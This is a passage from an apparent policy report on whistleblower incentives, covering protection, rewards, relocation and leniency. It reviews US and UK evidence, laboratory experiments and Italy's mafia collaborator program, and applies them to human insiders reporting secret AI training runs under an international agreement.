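- People may suffer retaliation in one member state while living in another, and it is hard for them to get a remedy. One proposal is for all member states to recognize a whistleblower's status once any of them has granted it.

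Whistleblowers in the EU still have trouble carrying their protection across a border, even though member countries share a court and thousands of laws. People relocated under an AI agreement could face the same problem, so the agreement would have to settle in advance which country recognizes a whistleblower's status, who pays for the move and what happens if the host government changes its mind.

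Some authorities also want to withdraw protection from people whose reports lack enough evidence, even if they honestly believed what they reported. This would save investigators' time, but insiders would have to guess whether an official would find their evidence sufficient, and they would learn the answer only after reporting. A program could instead protect everyone who reports in good faith and reserve relocation, which costs far more, for people whose information it has been able to check.

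### When losing a job costs less

The best evidence that protection affects reporting comes from a study of American unemployment benefits. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) reasoned that higher benefits make dismissal less frightening, so if fear of dismissal keeps people silent, raising benefits should lead more of them to report.

US states raise their unemployment benefits at different times, so employees in one state may become better protected while those in another do not. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos used large increases to study employees' safety complaints to the regulator about individual workplaces. Complaints rose after the increases, and so did the number of violations and penalties.

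The increases were larger at firms with poor employee relations, weak internal controls and little monitoring, where retaliation is more likely. This pattern supports the explanation, because the effect of an unrelated cause, such as a general rise in public spending on workers, would be less likely to concentrate in these firms.

*The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, a summary of the same research, estimates that a law that completely prevented whistleblowers from losing their jobs would increase complaints by 36.9 percent. No state has such a law, so this estimate is extrapolated from smaller changes. Benefits usually replace only part of a worker's pay for a limited time, and workers might respond more or less strongly to removing the whole loss than to removing part of it.

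The estimate is large for a policy that pays nothing for the report itself. Court rulings that raised awards under the False Claims Act increased the number of suits by about 7 percent. This doesn't mean that protection works five times as well as money, because the first figure is the effect of removing a risk completely, and the second is the effect of modestly raising awards that were already high. Filing a safety complaint is also much easier than filing a lawsuit.

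But an increase of 37 percent would still leave many people silent. If 10 of every 100 employees who see a hazard complain today, complete job security would raise that to about 14. The other 86 might fear their colleagues' hostility, doubt that anyone would act, or not know whom to call.

The rise in violations and penalties suggests that the extra complaints had merit, as the researchers conclude, but it doesn't show that they were as good as the earlier ones. For example, if 100 complaints used to uncover 40 violations and 120 now uncover 44, only 4 of the 20 extra complaints uncovered a violation, half the earlier rate. Judging the quality of the extra complaints requires comparing how much complaints and violations each rose.

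Higher benefits might also have led to more actual hazards, for example if workers became less careful or employers spent less on safety. The researchers report ruling out an increase in underlying misconduct. That finding and the pattern across firms make the study stronger evidence about the effect of protection than any of the European counts.

Some evidence suggests that protection also prevents violations. Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2022), in *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, studied a rule that many US states adopted at different times. It forbids employers to fire workers for whistleblowing or claiming compensation for an injury. Injuries fell substantially where states adopted it. Changes in reporting can't easily explain the fall, because workers who feel safer from retaliation should report more of their injuries, which would raise the recorded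 number. But because the rule covers both whistleblowing and compensation claims, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from each protection.

In the simple model of reporting, both policies reduce L, the expected loss from retaliation. Unemployment benefits are money, but they aren't an award, because a person who reports and keeps her job receives nothing. A relocated engineer's housing and living allowance would work in much the same way, since they replace what she gives up.

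The comparison with AI has two weaknesses. Employees who complain about an unsafe machine may have to work next to it, so they benefit directly if the regulator acts, while an engineer who exposes a training run does not. Relocation also requires people to leave home, whereas unemployment benefits require nothing of them. The American result supports the idea that people report more when retaliation hurts less, but it doesn't show how many would leave home in exchange for protection.

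### The British case against payment

European governments have mostly preferred protecting whistleblowers to paying them, and the UK's financial regulators gave an influential defense of that choice in 2014. The Financial Conduct Authority and the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority had studied the American award programs after a parliamentary commission on banking asked for research into them. Their note to Parliament, *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers*, advised against copying the programs.

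The regulators saw no evidence that awards increased the number or quality of reports. They argued that awards help only the few people whose information leads to a large fine, though others take the same risk. They warned that money might tempt people to spread rumors, accuse the innocent or let a violation grow to earn a larger award. It might draw reports away from companies' own channels, and defense lawyers could use the payment to discredit a witness in court. The program would also be complicated and expensive to run. The regulators thought that better protection and better internal channels would do more good.

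In *Myths and Numbers on Whistleblower Rewards* (2021), Nyreröd and Spagnolo compared the regulators' claims with research and figures from the American programs. They concluded that the evidence contradicted most of the claims or gave them little support.

The regulators' statement about evidence is now out of date, though it was reasonable when they made it, less than two years after the SEC paid its first award. Larger awards under the False Claims Act brought in slightly more suits without a visible loss of quality, and they did not make employees less likely to complain internally first. The costs look small compared with the savings, at least in the large Medicare cases that Leder-Luis studied.

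The regulators' point about fairness has held up much better. Most people who send the SEC a tip or sue under the False Claims Act get nothing. Awards may bring the government valuable information and still be a poor way to look after the people who provide it. But that is a reason to add protection to awards, and the regulators presented protection as an alternative to them.

The worry about paid witnesses applies to relocation too. A new home in a rich country could be worth more to some people than a cash award, and a government accused of cheating would say the witness had invented the story to get it. Inspectors could answer this only with evidence that doesn't depend on the witness's word, such as the chips themselves.

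British policy has since moved toward payment. In 2023 the competition regulator raised its maximum reward for information about cartels from £100,000 to £250,000. Lockhart's *The Inside Track* (2024), a report for the Royal United Services Institute, a security think tank, supported awards for information about economic crime. In November 2025 the tax authority introduced a program closer to the American model. When a tip leads to the recovery of at least £1.5 million in tax, the program offers 15 to 30 percent of the amount collected, so the smallest award would be £225,000.

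Some EU authorities favor using violators' fines to compensate whistleblowers for their losses, a compromise that avoids most of the British regulators' objections. An engineer who lost €80,000 in wages would receive €80,000 whatever the size of the violation, so she would have no reason to exaggerate it or wait for it to grow. NEIWA reports that some countries already fund financial support from penalties and that the response has been positive.

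## Laboratory and survey experiments on rewards and protection

In a laboratory, unlike in a real workplace, researchers know how many violations took place and which reports are false. Participants use computers to play a game for money in which one person can gain by breaking a rule at others' expense and another can report it. The software records every violation, including those that nobody reports.

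Several experiments also ask potential reporters to decide in advance what they would do in each of two cases, one where the rule had been broken and one where it hadn't. The share who would report a violation in the second case is a rate of false reports.

### Protection that anyone can claim

*Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) tested protection against dismissal on 648 participants, nearly all students at the University of Hamburg. In each of 30 rounds, participants played in new groups of four. An employer could break a rule to gain 50 points. An employee saw what the employer had done and could report it. A prosecutor, who saw only whether there was a report, decided whether to investigate. The fourth person made no decisions, but lost 70 points if the employer got away with misconduct and 50 if the prosecutor discovered it.

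An investigation always revealed the truth, and a guilty employer paid a 60-point fine. At the end of the round, the employer could dismiss the employee, who then earned nothing instead of a 40-point wage.

Half of the employees, chosen at random, had low productivity, so the employer could earn more by replacing them. Without protection, employers dismissed almost all of these employees, whether or not they had reported. They kept nearly every productive employee who stayed silent but dismissed 30 percent of those who reported, even though this cost the employer money.

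The main versions of the game differed in what an employee had to do to be protected from dismissal. Where the table gives two figures, the first is for low-productivity employees and the second is for high-productivity employees.

| Who is protected | Report real misconduct | Report falsely | Reports that are true | Reports investigated | Employers who break the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 76% / 64% | 23% / 14% | 71% | 93% | 38% / 42% |
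| Anyone who reports | 97% / 89% | 81% / 38% | 58% | 65% | 39% / 56% |
| Anyone whose report is investigated | 90% / 81% | 72% / 27% | 54% | 79% | about 40% |
| Anyone whose report proves true | 92% / 80% | 19% / 5% | 76% | 79% | about 30% |

The last two misconduct rates are rough estimates worked out from the other columns. The same calculation gives 39 and 47 percent for the first two rows, close to the actual averages of 40 and 48 percent.

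The second row represents laws that protect anyone with a reasonable belief that a violation occurred, as the EU directive does. This protection made employees more willing to report real misconduct, but it also made false reports much more common. An employee with low productivity would almost certainly lose her job if she stayed silent, and a false report saved it at no cost. Someone who already wants to move abroad would have the same incentive to report falsely if whistleblowers got asylum.

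Contrary to Mechtenberg and colleagues' predictions, protection did not lead prosecutors to detect more misconduct or employers to commit less. Without protection, employees reported about 70 of every 100 violations. Prosecutors investigated 65 of these and another 6 that nobody had reported, so they caught 71. When every report earned protection, employees reported about 92, but prosecutors caught only 62 because they ignored a third of the reports.

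### Why prosecutors investigated less

The published version of *Whistle-Blower Protection* concludes that false reports can't be the whole explanation. Drafts from 2017 and 2018 had relied on that explanation, arguing that fraudulent claims weakened prosecutors' incentive to investigate.

The payoffs show why. Investigating a guilty employer left the prosecutor 10 points better off than doing nothing, while investigating an innocent one cost 20 points. If p is the share of reports that are true, investigating pays when

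10 × p > 20 × (1 − p)

which means that more than two-thirds of reports must be true. Without protection, 71 percent were, so investigating was just worthwhile. When every report earned protection, the share fell to 58 percent, and a prosecutor who cared only about points should have ignored them all. Up to this point, false reports explain the drop in investigations well.

But when only true reports earned protection, 76 percent of reports were true, more than in the game without protection. Prosecutors should therefore have investigated at least as often, but they investigated 79 percent of reports, compared with 93 percent without protection. Mechtenberg and colleagues suggest that prosecutors may underestimate how informative a report is when they know that the person making it stands to gain. Officials might be just as suspicious of an engineer who asks to relocate to their country,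 even if her information is good.

The prosecutor's calculation would be different under an AI agreement, because missing a violation could be far worse than a wasted inspection. If missing one were 50 times as bad, investigating would be worthwhile even if only 2 percent of tips were true. But the official who decides whether to investigate would have to answer for the staff time and diplomatic complaints from a wasted inspection, while everyone would share the benefit of catching a violation.

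### Requiring proof

In the laboratory, when only reports that proved true earned protection, employees reported real misconduct about as often as when any investigated report did, but far fewer of them made false reports. Employers also broke the rule less often. One likely reason is that an honest employer could now dismiss an unproductive employee, who could no longer save her job with a false report.

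Mechtenberg and colleagues don't recommend this rule as a policy, because the investigations in their experiment were immediate and never wrong, whereas real ones can take years. They mention the case of Heinisch, a German geriatric nurse who truthfully reported misconduct by her employer. Several German courts refused to reverse her dismissal before the European Court of Human Rights ruled in her favor.

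An engineer in a secret AI project would need to leave the country before inspectors had confirmed her report, and perhaps before they had arrived. A program could move her to temporary safety as soon as she gave plausible evidence, and make permanent settlement depend on what inspectors found. The experiment supports putting that condition on permanent settlement. The offer of temporary safety would still attract some people with invented stories, since they may think even a temporary move is worth lying for.

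The results also depend on how badly employees need protection. In another version, replacements were no more productive than the weaker employees, so employers had less reason to dismiss anyone. Without protection, only about 5 percent of employees reported falsely. Protecting everyone who reported still raised that to around half, but this time it also reduced misconduct by employers with low-productivity employees, from 50 to 32 percent. There was no clear change among employers with productive employees.

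### What happens to trust at work

In *The Hidden Costs of Whistleblower Protection*, Wallmeier (2023) asked whether protection makes managers and employees less willing to work together. In his experiment with 147 students, a manager could embezzle money from a third person, and an employee could report it. The manager could then send the employee some of her own points, send nothing, or take up to 30 of the employee's points, which allowed her to retaliate. The experimenter tripled any points she sent, and the employee decided how much to give back.

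Wallmeier tested two kinds of protection. With immunity, a manager couldn't take points from an employee who had reported. With anonymity, the manager didn't learn about the report until she had decided whether to cooperate.

| | No protection | Immunity | Anonymity | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees who report real embezzlement | 72% | 87% | 84% | 89% |
| Employees who report falsely | 13% | 31% | 22% | 54% |
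| Managers who embezzle | 41% | 24% | 32% | 8% |
| Managers who cooperate | 30% | 26% | 34% | 17% |

Immunity clearly increased both true and false reports, while the increases from anonymity alone were too small to be statistically reliable. Immunity and anonymity together nearly eliminated embezzlement but halved cooperation compared with anonymity alone.

Wallmeier's explanation is that employees can prove their loyalty by keeping quiet about a manager's crime. Once managers stop embezzling, employees lose that chance, and managers have less reason to trust them. The data fit this account, since managers who had got away with embezzlement were more likely to cooperate afterwards. However, only 19 managers played the versions with anonymity. Immunity also always came in the second half of a session, so some of the changes may reflect what managers had learned in the first half.

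Protection deterred misconduct in Wallmeier's experiment but mostly failed to do so in the experiment by Mechtenberg and colleagues. The most important difference is probably that every report to Wallmeier's imaginary authority automatically led to an investigation, so a manager who expected a report could also expect a fine. If so, offering relocation will deter violations only if the verification body is known to follow up on tips.

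The loss of trust would be a drawback of protection in an ordinary company, but in a secret AI project it would benefit everyone outside the project. Leaders who can't tell which engineers are loyal will find it harder to delegate work.

### What rewards add

In *Motivating Whistleblowers*, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) studied cash rewards with 471 participants at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Participants were grouped into firms of one manager and two employees, who first solved puzzles together to build some loyalty. The manager could then break the law to double a fund that the whole firm shared, so employees profited from the crime they could report. Breaking the law cost six members of the public $1 each.

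Reporting cost an employee $2.50 and the manager $7. In half of the versions, the employee also received a $5 reward, for a net gain of $2.50. Butler and colleagues also varied whether members of the public knew that the crime harmed them and whether they could send a whistleblower a smiling or frowning face.

| | Would report without a reward | Would report with a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Public unaware of harm, can't send faces | 5 of 26 (19%) | 20 of 34 (59%) |
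| Public unaware of harm, can send faces | 2 of 22 (9%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Public aware of harm, can't send faces | 5 of 22 (23%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Public aware of harm, can send faces | 5 of 28 (18%) | 17 of 30 (57%) |

Overall, 17 percent of employees were willing to report without a reward and 46 percent with one. The increase is much larger than the 7 percent rise in suits after the False Claims Act rulings, but those rulings only raised an existing award, and employees in the experiment risked only a few dollars.

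Expected public approval also affected reporting, even though it was shown only as a face on a screen. The possibility of being judged made employees less willing to report when the public didn't know that the crime harmed it, and more willing when the public did know, but only if there was also a reward. People may therefore be more willing to expose a hidden training run if the public already understands why such runs are dangerous.

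Butler and colleagues did not let employees accuse an innocent manager, so their results can't show whether rewards attract false reports. The results also provide little evidence about deterrence, because only about 8 percent of managers broke the law.

Punishing silence may work even better than rewarding reports. Schmolke and Utikal's *Whistleblowing: Incentives and situational determinants* (2016), since published in the Journal of Business Economics, compared the two in an experiment with 505 participants. One person in each group of five could abandon an equal split of the money to take more for himself. This also enriched one other member, took 40 of another's 100 points and left the rest unaffected. Reporting him cost 6 points. Depending on the version, members received 10 or 50 points for reporting, lost 10 or 50 for staying silent, or were only told that they had to report.

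All three approaches increased reporting, and fines had the strongest effect. A reward of 50 points and a fine of 50 points gave the same financial incentive, since either one made reporting 44 points better than silence. With the reward, people gained 44 points by reporting and nothing by staying silent, while with the fine they lost 6 points by reporting and 50 by staying silent. People seem to dislike losing money more than they like gaining it, and reporting to avoid a fine also removes the risk of a large loss.

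Fines would be hard to use against a secret AI project. The authority would have to know who had stayed silent, and it usually learns that only after someone else reports. A government that ordered the project would also not fine its staff for keeping it secret. A duty to report without fines would be easier to impose, and companies could write one into employment contracts.

Schmolke and Utikal also found that people harmed by the misconduct were more likely to report it than those who gained from it or were unaffected. This is discouraging for reporting on AI, because engineers who know about a hidden project are more likely to profit from it than to suffer immediate harm.

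Survey experiments can test a wider range of laws, because participants only have to say what they would do. Schmolke and Utikal describe one by Feldman and Lobel (2010), who asked people to imagine discovering fraud by their employer. Different participants read about protection, a high or low reward, a duty to report, or a fine for silence. People with a strong moral motive gave similar answers whatever the law said. Those with a weak motive were most willing to report when the reward or the fine was high. Overall, answers differed fairly little between the laws.

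If real insiders respond like the participants in experiments, a money award would mainly add reports from people who don't feel strongly about the violation. It might do little for a morally committed engineer who stays silent out of fear, and protection would be a better way to get her to report.

### When payment backfires

Crowding out happens when payment weakens a moral motive. For example, someone who would report a colleague out of duty may be less willing to if it would look as though she did it for money. A reward can reduce reporting if it deters more people than it attracts.

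The clearest case comes from outside the laboratory. In *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, Fiorin asked employees of the Afghan Ministry of Education to report confidentially on whether their colleagues came to work. He offered money to only some of them and varied whether they expected the reports to have consequences, in some cases by giving examples of the penalties that absent colleagues might face. When employees expected consequences, payment made them less willing to report. Fiorin attributes this to a moral aversion to being paid for harming others.

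Berger, Perreault and Wainberg, in *Hijacking the Moral Imperative*, also found that in certain contexts an incentive program can lead to less reporting than offering no incentives. They argue that an offer of money makes people think about what they stand to gain instead of what is right.

If so, the danger should be greatest when the payment is small or unlikely. The US tax agency, for instance, pays whistleblower awards only if at least $2 million is in dispute, according to ASIS International's *whistleblowing money v. motivation* (2018). An employee who discovers a $500,000 fraud might think first about the award, find that she doesn't qualify and lose interest, although she might have reported the fraud if nobody had mentioned money.

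Most of the laboratory results don't show rewards crowding out other motives for reporting. Rewards increased reporting in three of the four situations that Butler and colleagues tested, and the possibility of public judgment didn't weaken their effect. Butler and colleagues also cite Breuer's (2013) experiment on tax evasion, in which rewards had a strong positive effect with little sign of crowding out.

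The reward had no effect in one situation in Butler and colleagues' data, when the public knew about the harm but couldn't respond. They suggest that visible harm gives employees a stronger moral motive, which the payment displaces. But a stronger motive should also have led more employees to report without a reward, and that rate was only slightly higher, at 23 percent compared with 19 percent when the harm was hidden. With only 22 and 24 employees in the two groups, chance is a reasonable explanation. The result is still worth testing again, because a confidential award for exposing a widely understood danger would create much the same situation.

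Together, the experiments suggest that payment is most likely to backfire when it is too small to matter or when the report will hurt colleagues who are not much to blame. Reports about AI could easily hurt such colleagues. An engineer might be glad to expose the executives who ordered an illegal training run but hate being paid to send her teammates to prison. Leniency for junior staff could ease that conflict.

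Relocation may also avoid some of the problem, because it looks more like compensation for a loss than a prize. Protection against dismissal didn't reduce true reports in either Hamburg experiment. But a house in a rich country could still look like a bribe to the engineer and to the people she leaves behind, and these experiments didn't test this.

### Accomplices and hand-picked teams

The employees in most of these games are innocent witnesses. In other experiments, participants took part in the violation themselves, usually as members of a cartel, a group of firms that secretly agree on prices. Schmolke and Utikal summarize two that reached different conclusions about rewards. In Apesteguia and colleagues (2007), participants played once, and offering a reward to a cartel member who reported the others led to many cartels and high prices. In Bigoni and colleagues (2012), participants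 played repeatedly, and the reward led to very high reporting rates, which broke up cartels and lowered prices.

Evidence on bribery suggests the opposite about repetition. Butler and colleagues cite an experiment by Abbink and Wu (2017) in which amnesty and rewards strongly deterred bribes between strangers but were much less effective when the same people dealt with each other repeatedly. A covert AI project would involve long relationships, so neither result necessarily applies to it.

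Mechtenberg and colleagues cite Reuben and Stephenson (2013), who found that people reported misconduct less often in groups that had formed by choice than in groups the experimenters had put together. This supports the concern that a violator could keep a project secret by choosing its staff for their loyalty. The other experiments used random groups, so they probably make reporting look easier than it would be in such a team.

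### How far the laboratory is from exile

The stakes in these experiments are tiny. In the experiment by Mechtenberg and colleagues, losing a job cost an employee €2.67 if the computer happened to select that round for payment. The highest reward that Schmolke and Utikal offered was €2.50. Such small stakes probably make both honest and dishonest reporting more common than they would be in a real workplace, because participants lose little by following their conscience and do little harm by lying.

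Participants also made most of these decisions before they knew what the other person had done. Butler and colleagues defend this method with a review of earlier experiments, which found that effects found with it also appear when people respond directly. They acknowledge that the method may miss the strong emotions of discovering a real crime.

Most of the participants were students, who have no careers or families at risk in the game. Some researchers recruit professionals instead. *Is a Uniform Approach to Whistle-Blowing Regulation Effective* describes an experiment with 98 American and 84 German accountants. But the accountants were also role-playing, in an imagined case of fraud, and Schmolke and Utikal cite research that found only a weak correlation between what people say they would do and what they do. Feldman and Lobel's participants also predicted that they would report more readily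 than other people, which can't be true of everyone.

The biggest gap for this report's question is that these experiments leave out the burden that protection itself can place on the protected person (C in the simple model of reporting). In the games, an employee who is safe from dismissal keeps her wage and her place.

The payoffs in Mechtenberg and colleagues' experiment suggest what adding that burden might do. Suppose employees who report can leave the firm and receive 15 points instead of their wage of 40. A productive employee who reports without protection has a 70 percent chance of keeping her job, worth 28 points on average, so she would turn the offer down. An unproductive employee expects to lose her job anyway, so she would accept, even if she had to invent a violation. The offer would then attract mostly people with little to lose and would do nothing for the best-placed witnesses.

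That result would reverse for a productive employee who faced something much worse than dismissal. Experimenters can't threaten participants with prison, but they could make dismissal more costly and make protected employees give up part of their earnings from later rounds. This would at least show how the cost of leaving affects the share of reports that are true.

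## Relocation with leniency: Italy's 1991 law on mafia collaborators

Many protected people in Italy have had to give up their homes, jobs and names, losses that the laboratory games leave out. At the end of 2024 the state was protecting 3,090 people, according to the interior ministry's report to parliament, *Relazione sulle speciali misure di protezione* (2025). Three-quarters were relatives of someone who had talked to the authorities. Of the 761 who had talked, 707 were collaborators of justice, who usually hoped for a shorter sentence as well as safety. Only 54 were witnesses of justice, the innocent people whose position is closest to that of an engineer who reports a hidden AI project.

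### Why Italy began protecting insiders

Some members of the Sicilian mafia talked to the authorities before 1991, but the state did little to protect them. The first known collaborator, Leonardo Vitale, came forward in 1973. People dismissed him as mentally ill, and the mafia eventually killed him, according to *Collaboratori e testimoni di giustizia* (2022), a report by the Italian parliament's antimafia commission.

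Prosecutors had little success without insiders. Acconcia and colleagues describe a trial in the late 1960s in which the court convicted only ten of 114 defendants. In another, which opened in 1969, the court acquitted all 64.

Tommaso Buscetta's testimony in the 1980s changed this. He told the investigating judge Giovanni Falcone that a commission of leading bosses governed the Sicilian mafia, so prosecutors could hold the bosses responsible for crimes others carried out. He and Salvatore Contorno provided most of the crucial evidence for the Palermo maxi-trial, which ended in 1987 with 360 of the 474 defendants convicted. A 1982 law that made it a crime simply to belong to a mafia-type association also contributed to the improvement.

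Italy had no protection program at the time. Buscetta, who also testified in a large American drug case, went to live in the United States under a new identity. His case is an early example of one country sheltering another country's insider. But both governments wanted him to talk, whereas a government running a secret AI project would try to stop its engineers from leaving.

Few mafia members followed Buscetta's example in the 1980s. In November 1988 Falcone told an earlier parliamentary committee that suspects asked investigators every day why they should collaborate, and that nobody had an answer. He wanted a program like the American one for collaborators and their families, and said its aim was to prevent reprisals, not to give out prizes. His colleague Giacomo Conte said innocent people were just as afraid. Business owners facing extortion and relatives of murder victims had a lot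 to tell, he said, but the judges could not promise them protection and were in effect asking them to be heroes.

Falcone and Conte were campaigning for a new law, but they also talked to potential witnesses all the time, so their account is good evidence that fear kept many people silent.

Leniency had already worked against Italian terrorist groups, and in 1991 the government offered mafia members both leniency and protection. Over a thousand had agreed to collaborate by 2013, when Acconcia and colleagues described the program. For comparison, Italian courts convicted 5,443 people of mafia association between 1982 and 2001.

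Such a large change is strong evidence that the new policy as a whole brought insiders forward. It doesn't show how many would have come forward for protection alone, because the state also increased the punishment for members who stayed silent. In January 1992 the final judgment in the maxi-trial accepted Buscetta's account of the commission, which gave bosses and their men another reason to expect prison.

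### What collaborators receive

Prosecutors propose a person for protection, a commission headed by a junior interior minister decides, and a special police service carries out the decision. The first version of the law was so loosely worded that too many people got in. A reform in 2001 set stricter conditions:

- The person's statements must be reliable in themselves. They must also be new, complete or of considerable importance to an investigation or trial.
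- The person must be in serious and current danger because of those statements, and ordinary police protection must be inadequate.
- Collaborators must declare what they own, and the state can take over their assets.
- Leaving prison early became harder, and decisions about protection became separate from decisions about leniency.

The commission considers how important the information is when it judges the danger, because someone who can help convict a boss has more to fear than someone who repeats what the police already know. A similar rule for AI would make it harder to get a new home with a trivial report, but a violator might still punish an engineer severely for a report that inspectors found useless.

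The reform also created two levels of special protection. The lower level provides measures such as police surveillance and home alarms. People can move to a secret location only if those measures are not enough. The state then pays for their housing and gives them an allowance if they cannot work.

In 2024 these allowances cost about €16 million for collaborators and their relatives, or roughly €1,800 a month for each collaborator's household. Protection lasts for up to five years at a time, and the commission can renew it. A household that leaves the program normally receives two years' allowance as a lump sum, or up to five with a credible plan for work or a business, plus €10,000 toward housing. At €1,800 a month, the total is between €53,000 and €118,000. That may be a reasonable fresh start for a family whose income came from crime, but it would be a steep loss of income for most senior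 AI engineers.

Permanent new identities are rare, and the commission approved only 17 in 2024. Most people who need to hide their names receive temporary cover documents, which they can show to others but cannot use for legal transactions. They must return these when they leave the program. Someone who has worked and made friends under a false name for years might therefore have to go back to their real name just as protection ends.

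According to the Ministero dell'interno's *Relazione sulle speciali misure di protezione* (2024), the commission relaxed its policy in 2022 and 2023 to let people in this position ask to make the cover name permanent. It also wanted wider use of cover documents, because linked public databases and careless social media posts have made it riskier to live under a real name. An AI researcher would be even easier to trace, since publications, conference videos and professional contacts all point to the old identity.

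Collaborators sign an agreement to follow the security rules, answer investigators' questions and avoid contact with criminals. They may not discuss the facts of the case with anyone except the judicial authorities, the police and their lawyers. They can lose their protection if they break these rules. Between 2022 and 2024, the commission removed 140 people for violations, including 136 collaborators. The threat of removal helps the police keep order, but a person can lose protection while still in danger.

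### Did the law reduce murders?

Mafia murders rose until 1991, when the police recorded 719, and then fell by 83 percent, to 119 in 2007. Acconcia and colleagues see the turning point as evidence that the law deterred crime.

However, other murders were falling too. Acconcia and colleagues report that mafia murders were equal to roughly 50 percent of other intentional murders in 1991 and 20 percent in 2007. This implies that other murders fell from about 1,440 to 600. If mafia murders had fallen at the same rate, there would have been about 300 in 2007:

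719 × (600 ÷ 1,440) ≈ 300

There were actually 119, about 180 fewer. This difference is a more cautious measure of the change specific to mafia crime than the full drop of 600. It may be too cautious, because the police may have recorded some mafia killings as ordinary murders, and the law could then have reduced both totals. To limit this problem, Acconcia and colleagues also looked at regions with almost no mafia presence. Murders there did not show the same rise and fall. Robberies of banks and post offices increased across the country during the 1990s.

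Starting the comparison in 1991 also makes the decline look larger, because that was the worst year in the data. Governments often pass tough laws when crime is at a peak, so some decline would have been likely even without the law.

One possible cause is the end of a mafia war, but Acconcia and colleagues consider this unlikely because murders followed a similar pattern in four provinces with different mafias: Naples, Caserta, Catania and Reggio Calabria. But this also weakens their own explanation, because Reggio Calabria is a stronghold of the 'Ndrangheta, the Calabrian mafia, and few of its members collaborated. Testimony was therefore probably not the main cause in that province. Calabrian bosses may have become more careful because they feared that their men would talk, or police work may have improved throughout the south.

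Murders are also an imperfect measure of the mafias' strength, because a mafia that has defeated its rivals may kill fewer people and earn more from extortion and public contracts.

### Did it lead to more prosecutions?

Acconcia and colleagues measured prosecutions by dividing the number begun by the number of offenses the police reported. The ratio can exceed 1 because one police report may lead to several prosecutions, especially if a collaborator reveals further crimes. They calculated it for mafia association and for ordinary criminal association, whose members could not receive leniency under the 1991 law.

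Before the law, the national ratio for mafia association was lower than the other ratio. It jumped in 1992 and eventually reached about 2, while the other stayed around 1.

The provincial data cover 1993 to 2005. In the four southern regions where the mafias are strongest, the ratio for mafia association rose by an average of 0.116 a year, or about 1.4 over twelve years. The ratio for ordinary criminal association rose by an average of 0.029 a year, or about 0.35 over the same period. In the rest of Italy, mafia prosecutions showed no clear trend.

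This fits the idea that collaborators gave prosecutors new cases, but without provincial figures from before the law, nobody can check whether the two ratios were already diverging. A shift of resources toward fighting the mafia could also have contributed. Acconcia and colleagues add that a new generation of more aggressive prosecutors could have caused both the rise and the law itself. If infighting had already left many members willing to defect, the same offer might have achieved much less a few years earlier.

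The ratio has its own weaknesses. It rises when the police report fewer offenses, even if prosecutors start no more cases. It also counts prosecutions based on false accusations the same as those based on true ones.

Acconcia and colleagues consider the arrest of bosses a better test. More police funding might increase arrests of every kind, but testimony from ordinary members should be especially useful against the people who gave them orders. As their model predicts, mafias with more collaborators relative to the number of people prosecuted also had more arrests of dangerous fugitives between 1995 and 2005. But the researchers compared only a handful of mafias and left out the main one in Puglia, where the police had arrested just two such fugitives.

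They also found no significant change in the trend after the 2001 reform. So there is no sign that the stricter conditions reduced prosecutions, although four years of data may be too few to show an effect. The number of protected people was lowest between 2006 and 2008, then rose to a peak in 2016. The low point may partly reflect the reform, but the later growth shows that stricter rules did not stop people from collaborating.

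### More collaborators where courts convict

A mafia member who expects an acquittal has little reason to betray his boss. Acconcia and colleagues tested this by comparing the number of new collaborators in each judicial district from 2000 to 2007 with the share of mafia defendants whom the courts acquitted. They accounted for lasting differences between districts and for nationwide changes from year to year.

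In the ten districts with the most mafia activity, fewer members collaborated when acquittals were more common. The relationship was also negative in a larger sample that included districts with less mafia activity, but it was not statistically significant.

The causation could run in the other direction, since testimony helps prosecutors win cases and so lowers the acquittal rate. To deal with this, Acconcia and colleagues used earlier convictions for corruption to predict changes in acquittals. They reasoned that convicting corrupt officials makes the courts work better, and that collaborators who join later can't have caused those convictions. With this method, they estimate that a 10-percentage-point increase in the acquittal rate reduces the number of new collaborators by about 2.6 per district each year.

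This estimate is less secure than the general finding. Acconcia and colleagues recognize that many corruption convictions may be a sign of widespread corruption. A campaign against corruption may also pressure mafia members directly. A low acquittal rate doesn't prove that courts are accurate, because a court that convicts innocent people would also have one.

Still, the result makes sense, and it suggests that inspections and leniency would support each other under an AI agreement. Staff who have taken part in a banned project gain almost nothing from leniency if they think the project will stay hidden, so leniency will attract them more if they think inspectors are likely to discover the project anyway.

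### Who stayed silent

Collaborators rarely talked before they were under investigation, so leniency might be most useful to an AI agreement after inspectors have found one illegal site and need to learn who ordered it and whether there are others.

The most powerful bosses generally refused to talk. Salvatore Riina and Bernardo Provenzano, two leaders of the Sicilian mafia, refused despite several life sentences and claimed to be protecting their status as men of honor. The leaders of a secret AI project might refuse to testify for similar reasons, since they would lose the most power and carry the most blame. The Italian evidence gives more reason to hope for testimony from their subordinates.

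The 'Ndrangheta has been the hardest mafia to penetrate. At the end of 2008, only 95 of the 833 collaborators in the program had belonged to it. It recruits through blood relationships, so a member who talks may have to testify against his father or brothers. The Sicilian mafia and the Camorra, the mafia of the Naples area, rely less on family ties to recruit, and each accounted for about a third of the collaborators.

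Besides family loyalty, the 'Ndrangheta's close ties to local officials may discourage members from collaborating. A member who suspects the police or prosecutors of working with his bosses has good reason not to confide in them.

The pattern has since weakened. By the end of 2024, the number of collaborators linked to the 'Ndrangheta had risen to 126, while the number linked to other groups had fallen from 738 to 581. This raised the 'Ndrangheta's share from 11 to 18 percent. Family ties seem to make members slower to defect, but some still do. These figures don't measure how willing 'Ndrangheta members are to collaborate compared with members of other groups, because the size of each organization is uncertain.

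Few AI engineers work with close relatives, but staff chosen for their loyalty could be similarly slow to defect. Relocation could also be least effective for those with the largest families, since the state would have to move or protect more people. In Italy, each collaborator brings an average of three relatives into the program.

### The innocent witnesses

The 1991 decrees did not mention innocent witnesses. Officials applied the rules for collaborators to them until the 2001 reform gave witnesses their own legal status. Most of the rules still came from a system designed for criminals. A separate law for witnesses followed in 2018.

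Under that law, a witness of justice must have given reliable and relevant information about a crime and be in serious danger because of it. The witness must not have a conviction for a connected crime or have profited from contact with the criminals. Paying the mafia under threat or being related to a suspect does not disqualify a witness.

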